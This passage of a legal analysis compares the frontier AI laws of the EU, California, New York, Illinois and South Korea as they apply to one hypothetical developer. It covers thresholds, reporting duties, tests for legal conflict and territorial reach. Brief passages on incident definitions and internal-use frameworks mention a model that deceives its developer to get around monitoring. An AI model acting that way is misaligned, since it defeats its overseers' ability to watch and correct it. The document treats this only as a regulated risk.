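# Frontier AI developers under several laws at once: duplicated duties and genuine conflicts

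## Which frontier AI laws can bind one developer at the same time?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024, several governments have passed laws on the severe risks of these models, such as the risk that a model could carry out a cyberattack without human direction or help someone make a biological weapon. The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois all have statutes that apply to such developers. Supplying a model in a jurisdiction is generally enough to bring a company under its law, even if the company has no office there. A developer can therefore have duties in all five jurisdictions for the same model.

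A hypothetical company based in San Francisco took in $4 billion last year and has just finished training a model on about 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. It sells the model through an app and an interface that other businesses use to build their own products, and has paying customers in Paris, Seoul, Chicago and Manhattan.

Most of these laws use training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. It is a stand-in for capability that a developer can estimate before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the three American states set their threshold at 10^26, so the imagined model exceeds both. The company also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it a "large frontier developer" under the state laws and subjects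 it to their heavier duties.

These laws mainly require three kinds of document. A safety framework describes the company's standing approach to severe risks: which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which results would cause concern, what safeguards would follow and who decides. A model report applies the framework to one model and gives the tests, results and safeguards. Developers already publish similar documents called "system cards" or "model cards". In an incident report, the developer tells an authority that something has gone wrong. EU law calls the reportable event a "serious incident". The state laws use the term "critical safety incident", which covers certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, as well as some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

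### The European Union

The AI Act applies directly in every member state. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable ones. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises these models) and protect the model against theft and tampering. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever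 is higher.

These articles are short. The Code of Practice of July 2025 spells out how a developer can meet them, and following it is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives the example of Meta, which declined to sign the Code. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show by other adequate means that it complies. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's point by point, and warns that it may face more requests for information. The imagined company has signed the Code.

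### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first state to enact a frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and issue a model report with each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and send the office regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models. The developer has considerable freedom to decide what its framework promises, but it must then keep those promises. Kodama and Chen note that a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

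Under this design, developers create their own risk management because they hold most of the technical knowledge. They must disclose it, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires a safety framework, model reports, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, much as California does, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident where California allows 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. Large frontier developers must file a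 disclosure statement with that office, naming their owners and contact persons, and pay a share of its running costs. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also makes its duties "cumulative" with those under any other law, so the imagined company cannot answer a New York complaint by showing that it has satisfied California's law.

Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and list of required documents closely follow those in the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a mandatory yearly audit by an independent third party. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties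 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

### South Korea and the White House Accord

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. It also requires larger foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), a voluntary one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

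| Regime | Regulator | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55, with the voluntary Code of Practice | AI Office | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for models with systemic risk also evaluation, risk reduction, security and serious-incident reports |
| California SB 53 | Cal OES receives reports; Attorney General enforces | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, model reports, critical-safety-incident reports, internal-use risk summaries, whistleblower protection |
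| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces | 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, model reports, critical-safety-incident reports, internal-use risk summaries, disclosure statement, share of the office's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Model reports, critical-safety-incident reports, internal-use risk summaries, disclosure statement and fee, whistleblower protection; later a safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
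| South Korea AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 | Risk management for the largest models, local representative, notices and labels for AI-generated content |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | None; a federal task force follows up | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight |

### What applies on 6 December 2026, and what starts on 1 January 2027

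On 6 December 2026, the AI Act, SB 53 and the Korean statute all bind the imagined company. If it had signed the Accord, it would also have political deadlines that no statute requires it to meet. A federal task force has met the six signatories, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

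On 1 January 2027, the number of laws binding the company rises to five. New York and Illinois both prohibit a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The prohibition covers models already in use, so the company needs both filings to keep serving customers in those states, even if it releases nothing that month.

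If the company launches its next model on 20 December, it publishes a model report that meets California's requirements and prepares the fuller report that the Code of Practice requires for the AI Office. If the launch slips to 10 January, the public report must also meet New York's and Illinois's requirements, and Illinois requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format. If the model then causes a critical safety incident, the company owes reports to authorities in three states instead of one, in addition to any it owes in Brussels.

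From January 2027, Illinois requires a developer's model reports to summarise the risk assessments made under its safety framework, but it does not require the framework itself until 2028. This gap makes no practical difference to the imagined company, because California already requires it to have a framework. The extra year would help only a developer covered by Illinois law and neither of the other two laws.

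### Outdated summaries of the RAISE Act

Many descriptions of the RAISE Act still in circulation cover a text that is no longer law. Law firms summarised the bill as soon as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025. The March 2026 amendment then repealed all of Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law and replaced it with a new article that has the same number and name, so a search for either brings up both versions.

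The quickest way to tell the two versions of the RAISE Act apart is by how each defines a large developer. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), which was accurate when it appeared that July, describes a developer that has spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The final version instead uses California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A start-up that had spent $150 million on training and earned almost nothing would have been a large developer under the old text but is not one under the new. S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B are the bill numbers of the superseded text, and S. 8828 is the number of the current one.

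### A patchwork, or one law in several copies?

Commentators draw opposite conclusions from this list of laws. Some see a costly patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), writing for the law firm Skadden in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, said the state was adding to "an emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. The Trump administration has built policy on the same idea. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS.

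Others see the laws as already converging. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), written the same month about the same statute, found that the three states share the "same core regulatory template". CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the Code of Practice, an international set of company commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require a developer to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess its models' risks and reduce them.

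New York and Illinois list the same ten topics for a safety framework in the same order, and both define catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The added work may also be modest for the major developers. New York's legislators recorded in the bill that these companies were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so the laws partly make existing practice compulsory.

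Agreement across all nine frameworks is weaker evidence, because two documents can both count as safety frameworks while covering different risks in different detail. CSIS itself found that the frameworks differ in which models, risks and harms they cover, and that the EU's has the widest scope. Law firms differ in emphasis even when comparing two similar statutes, New York's and California's. Morrison Foerster thought the New York amendment might ease compliance across several states, while the law firm Wiley acknowledged in a client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), that the text had moved closer to California's but called other provisions "a marked departure".

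The two claims are partly about different things. People who see a patchwork tend to count authorities, forms and deadlines, while people who see convergence compare what the documents must contain. Both could be right about the imagined company if it can write one safety framework but must send much the same material to half a dozen offices. The patchwork would be a far more serious problem if the company had to write different things for different regulators, or could not obey one law without breaking another.

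## When do two laws conflict, and when do they only repeat each other?

Two laws that apply to the same company can relate in four ways. In *duplication*, both laws require the same work, so the company can do it once even if it must file it twice. New York and Illinois, for example, both require a safety framework to cover the same ten topics. In *divergence*, the laws require different things, but the company can satisfy both, often by following the stricter one. In *tension*, the company can obey both laws, but obeying one raises its legal risk under the other or in court. For instance, a frank incident report to a regulator may later help someone who sues over the incident. In a *genuine conflict*, the company has no way to satisfy both laws.

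A shared form would remove much of the duplication. A company can handle divergence by itself, at some cost, and careful drafting often reduces tension. In a genuine conflict, the company cannot lawfully meet both duties unless a legislature, regulator or court changes or waives one of them.

### Laws as sets of permitted conduct

In a simple model, each law permits some of the courses of action open to the company and forbids the rest. If P(A) is the set that law A permits and P(B) is the set that law B permits, the laws conflict when no course of action is in both sets, or P(A) ∩ P(B) = ∅. If at least one is in both, the company can obey both laws by choosing it.

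New York and California set different deadlines for reporting incidents. New York gives a developer 72 hours from the moment it reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, while California gives 15 days. If both clocks start together, any report that is on time for New York is also on time for California. The laws diverge, but a developer can comply with both by following the stricter one.

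The two states' reporting periods may start at different times. Suppose that California's 15 days run from the discovery of an event, and that New York's 72 hours start when the company has reason to believe the event was a critical safety incident. If the company investigates for 13 days before it has reason to believe this, New York's deadline falls on day 16, one day after California's. A report on day 15 still satisfies both states.

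Two deadlines cannot conflict as long as the company can meet the earlier one. A conflict over timing can arise only if a rule sets an earliest date. For example, if a court ordered the company to keep the incident secret for the first ten days, the company could not also report it within 72 hours.

Disclosure rules can conflict more directly. Suppose a transparency law requires the company to send its full test results to a foreign regulator, while a secrecy law forbids sending them abroad. The company cannot comply with both. Export controls and court orders for documents held abroad could each create such a conflict.

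Two laws genuinely conflict only if the conflict remains once the conduct is described in more detail, and often it doesn't. "Disclose" can mean publishing the results, showing them to an official at the company's own office, sending a summary, or sending the whole file under a licence. If the transparency law accepts a summary and the secrecy law covers only the exact prompts used in the tests, a summary without the prompts satisfies both. The state laws leave some room for such solutions. New York, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, lets developers make limited redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

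Checking laws two at a time is also not enough. Five laws make ten pairs, and all ten could be compatible while the five together are impossible to obey. Three invented rules show how:

- a company must report an incident within 72 hours;
- every report must include an outside auditor's confirmation;
- no outsider may see the incident data for the first five days.

The company could obey any two of these, but not all three. It could bring in the auditor at once, report without one, or report late, and each would break one of them.

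The model records only what each law permits, not how much work or risk a permitted act involves. A two-line incident report and a ten-page one may both be lawful everywhere, yet expose the company to very different lawsuits. To find tension, the company then has to compare the risks of the actions that all the laws permit.

### Which legal test applies to which pair of laws

Courts have no single test for conflict. The test depends on who made the two laws.

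| Laws in question | Legal basis | What a court decides | If the company wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law and state law | Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution | Whether a company can obey both, and whether the state law obstructs Congress's purposes | The state law has no effect where it conflicts |
| Laws of two US states | Dormant Commerce Clause | Whether a state law discriminates against out-of-state business or burdens interstate trade too heavily | The court strikes down the state law |
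| US law and foreign law, in a US court | International comity; foreign compulsion | Whether foreign law required what US law forbids | The court may dismiss the case or excuse the breach |
| EU law and certain US sanctions, in an EU court | EU blocking statute and Charter of Fundamental Rights | Whether enforcing the EU rule would cause disproportionate loss | The court may decline to enforce the rule in full |

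#### Federal law against state law

The Supremacy Clause makes federal law override conflicting state law, an effect called pre-emption. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly or by taking over a whole field of regulation. Where it has done neither, courts look for an implied conflict, and the strictest test is whether it is impossible to comply with both laws.

*Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963) concerned two standards for deciding whether Florida avocados were ripe. Federal rules used picking date, weight and size, while California required at least 8 per cent oil. The Supreme Court accepted that the standards differed but found that growers could comply with both, because they could meet the stricter one by leaving the fruit on the tree for longer.

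The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in two cases about generic drugs. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), state law required the manufacturers to strengthen their warnings, but federal law forbade them to change their labels on their own. The Court held that federal law overrode the patients' claims. It extended this reasoning in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013). Karen Bartlett had taken sulindac, a generic painkiller, and a rare reaction left her severely disfigured and nearly blind. A jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her more than $21 million. Five justices read New Hampshire law as requiring the manufacturer either to redesign the drug or to improve its warnings. Federal law prohibited both, and sulindac could not be redesigned anyway because it is a single molecule. The majority concluded that the company could not obey both laws and set the award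 aside.

The four dissenters agreed with the majority about what federal law prohibited. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that New Hampshire had never required a new label or design and had only made the company liable for an unreasonably dangerous product. A claim of impossibility thus depends heavily on how a court reads each duty, as it does in the set model.

Courts can also find a conflict when it is possible to obey both laws. Under the obstacle test, federal law overrides a state law that obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), Pennsylvania required foreign residents to register with the state although Congress had created a national register. People could have registered twice, but the Supreme Court held that the state law obstructed the federal scheme. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules had let carmakers choose between airbags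 and other restraints, and an injured driver argued that state law required an airbag. Honda could have complied with both laws by fitting one, but the Court rejected the claim because the federal regulator had wanted a mix of devices on the road.

The obstacle test has limits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the maker of a brand-name drug could strengthen its label without waiting for federal approval. The Supreme Court let an injured patient's claim stand and treated state lawsuits as a complement to federal drug regulation.

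For states regulating frontier AI, *Geier* is the more worrying precedent. If Congress gave developers a choice of reporting methods, a state law that required one of them could be pre-empted even though every developer could comply with it. But both tests apply only if there is a federal law. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework when Morrison Foerster published *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* in September 2026, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Pending bills could change this, although the firm thinks implied pre-emption is less likely because the states' equivalence clauses let a developer follow a qualifying federal standard instead.

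#### One state's law against another's

Neither New York law nor California law overrides the other. A company facing conflicting duties under the two has to rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state power that courts infer from Congress's authority over interstate trade.

For years, businesses read *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) broadly, arguing that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that tied local beer prices to those in neighbouring states. Pork producers used this argument to challenge Proposition 12, a California ban on selling pork from pigs "confined in a cruel manner", including pigs raised in other states. California imports almost all its pork, so the burden fell mainly on farmers outside the state. In their complaint, the producers put the increase in farm-level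 costs at about 9.2 per cent, according to Midpage, a legal research service.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against pork producers who had challenged a California law. According to the Court's syllabus, the producers conceded that California was not favouring its own farmers and asked instead for an "almost per se" rule against laws with effects outside the state. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that they "read too much into too little" (quoted in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Supreme Court Upholds California Limits on Pork Production*). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concludes that the decision narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine. The doctrine now consists mainly of a ban on discrimination, together with the *Pike v. Bruce Church* test, which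 weighs a law's local benefits against its burden on interstate trade. Most of the justices still accept that test, but the producers failed under it too.

After *Ross*, it is hard to challenge SB 53 merely because the law changes what a developer does outside California. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's law is less vulnerable to such a challenge than SB 53, because it covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York and SB 53 has no similar limit. That difference may still matter after *Ross*, because Proposition 12, the law at issue in that case, regulated sales inside California, whereas SB 53 regulates the developer's own documents and conduct.

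None of this directly settles what happens if two states issue contradictory orders. The Court came close to that problem in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required curved mudguards on lorries, Arkansas required straight ones, and a lorry fitted for one state was illegal in the other. The Court struck down the Illinois rule as too great a burden on interstate trade. The two laws did not genuinely conflict, because a haulier could in principle have obeyed both by changing the mudguards on the way, although doing so would have been very expensive.

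#### US law against foreign law

The leading American case on foreign law is *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Nineteen state attorneys general accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of conspiring to deny cover to certain environmental insurance policies in the United States. The reinsurers replied that their coordination was lawful in Britain and asked the courts not to hear the claims out of comity, or respect for another country's laws. *Throwback Thursday*, a Transnational Litigation Blog post by a lawyer who worked on the case as a Supreme Court clerk, recounts that the Court refused by five votes to four. Justice David Souter found no "true conflict" because British law did not require what American law prohibited.

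Under the set model, the British and American laws also did not conflict. British law let the reinsurers choose whether to coordinate and American law prohibited it, so they could comply with both by not coordinating. Likewise, an EU duty to hand over a test report does not conflict with American law merely because American law lets the developer keep the report private.

A company may have a defence if a foreign law compels an act that another law forbids. Transnational Litigation Blog explains that this defence, called foreign state compulsion, applies only if the company is likely to suffer severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign law and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

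Parties may dispute what foreign law requires. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, China's commerce ministry told the court that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate. In *Animal Science v. Hebei* (2018), the Supreme Court held that American judges must weigh such a statement but need not accept it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical* discusses a contradictory statement that China had made to the World Trade Organization. The appeals court reconsidered the case in 2021 and again dismissed it on grounds of comity, by two votes to one. Transnational Litigation Blog argues that this ruling was mistaken because the companies had not shown that they were likely to face a severe penalty or that they had tried to avoid the conflict. A developer that relies on foreign law should therefore expect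 to need more than a supportive letter from the foreign regulator.

#### The EU blocking statute

The European Union wrote its 1996 blocking statute specifically for conflicts with American rules. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with certain US sanctions, chiefly those on Cuba and Iran, that apply to business outside the United States. The European Commission can authorise a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or those of the EU.

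The main ruling on the EU's blocking statute is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021). In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions that barred anyone from trading with listed Iranian entities, even outside American territory. Telekom Deutschland then cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, a listed bank with a German branch that had always paid its bills on time. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, while German law allowed a fine of up to €500,000 for breaking the blocking statute.

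The Court held that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has contacted the company. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the sanctions, it has to prove another motive. If it fails, a national court may cancel the termination, provided that this does not cause the company disproportionate loss. The case then returned to Hamburg, where the court ruled against Telekom in October 2022. It found the result proportionate mainly because Telekom had never asked the Commission for an authorisation, according to *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute*, a 2023 case note in the *Common Market Law Review*.

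In theory, Telekom could have satisfied both legal systems by ending the contracts for a reason unrelated to the sanctions. But a company that is acting because of the sanctions cannot honestly use that option. An authorisation would have solved the problem by permitting Telekom, under EU law, to comply with American law.

The statute will rarely help a frontier developer directly, because it covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex. But the Hamburg court's reasoning matches the American good-faith condition. Under both, a company that breaks one of the conflicting laws is in a stronger position if it first asked for permission or tried to avoid the conflict.

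### Does leaving a market count as a way to comply?

The hypothetical company could avoid a conflict between EU and American duties by withdrawing its model from Europe. If withdrawal counts as one of its options, almost no conflicts are genuine, because a company can nearly always stop doing whatever brings it under a law.

The lower court in *Bartlett* took this view and said that the manufacturer could have stopped selling sulindac. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, rejected it because the U.S. Supreme Court had found impossibility in several earlier cases, and in each the company could have avoided the conflict by ceasing to act. Counting exit as compliance would therefore have made the doctrine "all but meaningless". Ballard Spahr, in *Supreme Court Rejects ‘Stop-Selling’ Argument in Conflict Preemption Cases*, reads the ruling as reaching well beyond medicines. The U.S.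 Chamber of Commerce had also raised a practical concern, according to its page for *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett*, that federally approved drugs would be sold in some states but not in others.

Justice Stephen Breyer answered in dissent that obeying both laws was not literally impossible, because the manufacturer could leave New Hampshire or stay and pay damages to the people it injured. He accepted that a state law forcing such a choice might sometimes obstruct a federal purpose, but he wanted courts to decide that separately. Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of assuming that federal approval gives a company a right to sell. Her point has force, since approval permits a company to sell a drug but doesn't require it to. The *Public Law Scholars amici brief* had similarly argued that even a state duty to stop selling would not have conflicted with the federal scheme.

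Alito's rule is the better one for sorting laws. A company that asks whether two laws conflict wants to know whether it can operate under both, and telling it to close the business does not answer that. The rule does not show that the company deserves relief, and it binds American courts only in disputes between federal and state law. In *Bank Melli*, the Court of Justice treated the possible loss of American business as a harm to weigh and did not presume that Telekom was entitled to stay in both markets.

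The boundary is harder to draw for software than it was for sulindac. A developer can remove a feature, delay a launch, or run one version of a model in Illinois and another in France. These measures may be costly, but they count as ways to comply, unlike withdrawing the model from one place, because the company still supplies its model in both.

Leaving a state's market may also fail to end a company's duties under that state's law. A company that stops selling in California may remain subject to SB 53 because the law has no territorial limit like New York's. A company that pulls out of New York two days after an incident would probably still have to report it.

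### Should a very high cost count as a conflict?

Some would go further and treat two laws as conflicting whenever obeying both would be ruinously expensive. This matches how businesses make decisions. Telekom's group could not lightly risk half its turnover, and the *Common Market Law Review* note describes such companies as having "no other economic choice". Parts of the law already consider cost. The *Pike* test weighs burdens on trade, *Bank Melli* requires courts to weigh likely losses, and the Commission considers a threat of bankruptcy when it decides whether to authorise compliance with American sanctions. The narrower test also has a gap. If giving up a market does not count as an option, it is not obvious why an option that costs the company more than the market is worth should count.

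No principle fixes how far costs must rise before two laws conflict. A 1 per cent rise is plainly not enough, and bankruptcy may well be. American courts have tried to weigh foreign and domestic interests case by case, with poor results. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Hartford Fire*, applied a list of eight factors and found that they clearly favoured Britain. Transnational Litigation Blog shows that he reached this result partly by quoting two factors selectively, leaving out the half of each that pointed to the United States. Scalia later called case-by-case adjustment of a law's geographic reach "a recipe for endless litigation and confusion".

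Compliance costs are also partly under a company's control and hard for outsiders to check. Under the same laws, a developer that builds a separate compliance team for each regulator will report higher costs than one that writes a single framework. If high cost were enough to establish a conflict, less efficient developers could claim one more easily.

The narrow definition is therefore more useful for comparing frontier AI laws, provided that the comparison also reports the cost of compliance. If two laws differ in ways that make it expensive to follow both, that can be a good reason to amend one of them, and in an extreme case a court may grant relief. But the company can still obey both laws, and a regulator can fairly expect it to do so until the rule is changed.

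## Which models, companies and activities does each law cover?

Two laws can conflict over a model only if both cover it. All the laws will cover the imagined company once New York's and Illinois's take effect. Coverage would vary by jurisdiction for a smaller model, a company with less revenue, or a model used only inside the company.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the EU and state laws in a guide last updated in July 2026. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* uses the New York text that Governor Hochul agreed in December 2025. The table combines findings from both sources with the wording of the EU and Illinois statutes.

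| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Territorial link | Placing the model on the EU market | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state | Stated only for the disclosure statement and fee |
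| Internal use | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Research | Exempt before the model reaches the market | No exemption for universities | Universities exempt for academic research | No exemption for universities |
| Open models | Partial exemption, but not for models with systemic risk | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |

### Compute and revenue

The tenfold difference between the EU and state compute thresholds matters most, but the rules for counting operations also differ. Illinois counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. California and New York also count later modifications. A model can therefore cross the state threshold after its release. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the updated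 version is a frontier model under these state rules, although the original was not.

Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. The Illinois definition does not mention this computing. Suppose the same company had used the extra 2 × 10^25 operations to generate training text with an older model. Its EU total would still be 1.1 × 10^26, but its Illinois total would arguably stay at 9 × 10^25.

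Businesses that fine-tune someone else's model rarely take on its developer's duties. In its guidelines, the Commission treats such a business as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is more than 10^26 operations for a model trained on 3 × 10^26. California's law has a similar effect because it defines a frontier developer, in Gluck's summary, by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use.

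The states' revenue test counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A laboratory with $60 million in sales is a large frontier developer if its parent earns $10 billion. A start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 takes on the heavier duties in January 2028.

### The Commission's power to add or exempt models

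In the EU, training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that it poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the factors the Commission weighs, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

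The state definitions do not allow such case-by-case adjustment. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the design questions California still faces in carrying out SB 53.

### Territorial reach

The AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the three state laws almost as broadly, as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That is a sensible working assumption for a model sold to the public.

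New York's territorial limit matters more for a model that is not on sale. Illinois requires a disclosure statement and fee only for models with a link to the state, but its duties to report incidents and summarise internal-use risks have no such limit.

South Korea's AI Basic Act extends to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Its implementing decree sets the compute threshold for the safety duties at 10^26 operations.

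### "Placing on the market" and models used only inside the company

Article 3 of the AI Act defines "placing on the market" as making a model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. An app, an interface for other businesses and a free download all qualify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

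It is less clear whether the duties apply when a company builds a powerful model and only uses it internally. On a narrow reading, they do not, because the company has not supplied the model to anyone. The broader reading relies on Recital 97, which excludes purely internal processes only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties can apply to an internal model if a public service depends on it, for example because it screens every request to the company's app. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should "always be subject" to the relevant duties.

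The narrow reading fits the articles better, and under EU law a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add a duty to it. A developer would still be unwise to rely on that reading, because the Commission's guidelines count internal use that is essential to a service as placing on the market. The AI Office is likely to start from those guidelines when it enforces the Act.

The dispute mainly concerns models that a company never intends to release. METR describes the Act's safety duties as binding a company whose model "is or will be deployed in the EU". On that reading, the company already has duties while its staff use a model in the months before launch.

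SB 53 expressly covers internal use. A large frontier developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send Cal OES summaries on internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. New York and Illinois have similar rules. But the state laws require a public model report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party.

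### Research and open models

Giving a model to outside researchers mainly for study or evaluation does not count as deployment in California or Illinois. A developer can therefore have an outside laboratory test a model before launch without first publishing a report. New York goes further and exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. Illinois has no such exemption, but its definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental organisations, so the law may not cover public universities anyway.

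An open model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Article 53 of the AI Act exempts providers of open models from keeping technical documentation and from informing businesses that build on the model, if the licence and published information meet certain conditions. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The state laws have no equivalent exemption. Illinois's definition of deployment includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must also publish a report.

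### Three models under every law

#### A model of 5 × 10^25 operations, sold in the EU and the United States

This model used five times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and half the compute threshold in the state laws. Its provider must notify the Commission and carry out the Article 55 duties. If the provider has signed the Code of Practice, it must also send the AI Office a model report before launch.

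In the three states, the developer's duties depend on what else it has trained. If this is its largest model, the developer has no duties under any of the state laws, even with $4 billion in revenue. If it also has a model above 10^26, it is a frontier developer and has duties for that larger model, but it need not publish a state model report for this one. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, developers to report incidents involving smaller models. New York's law does not include that encouragement. South Korea's compute threshold would also exclude the model if it were on sale there.

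#### A model of 2 × 10^26 operations, used only inside a company in California

If the developer earns more than $500 million, California requires it to cover the model in its safety framework, give Cal OES a summary of the risks from internal use, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not have to publish a model report because it has not deployed the model.

New York's law does not cover the model while all the work stays in California. If staff in a Manhattan office began using it, the company would arguably be operating it partly in New York.

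Under the Illinois statute, the company needs no disclosure statement for a model with no link to the state, but the duty to summarise internal-use risks applies to "its frontier models" without geographical limit. Read literally, the statute requires the company to send Illinois a summary even for a model that nobody there has ever used. A judge might well reject that reading, because Illinois courts generally presume that a statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. For a company that already files the summary in California, sending Illinois a copy would cost less than arguing the point.

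The EU's AI Act probably does not cover the model unless a service offered to Europeans depends on it. South Korea's law would not cover it either if the model affects neither the Korean market nor Korean users.

#### A model of 2 × 10^26 operations from a developer below the revenue line

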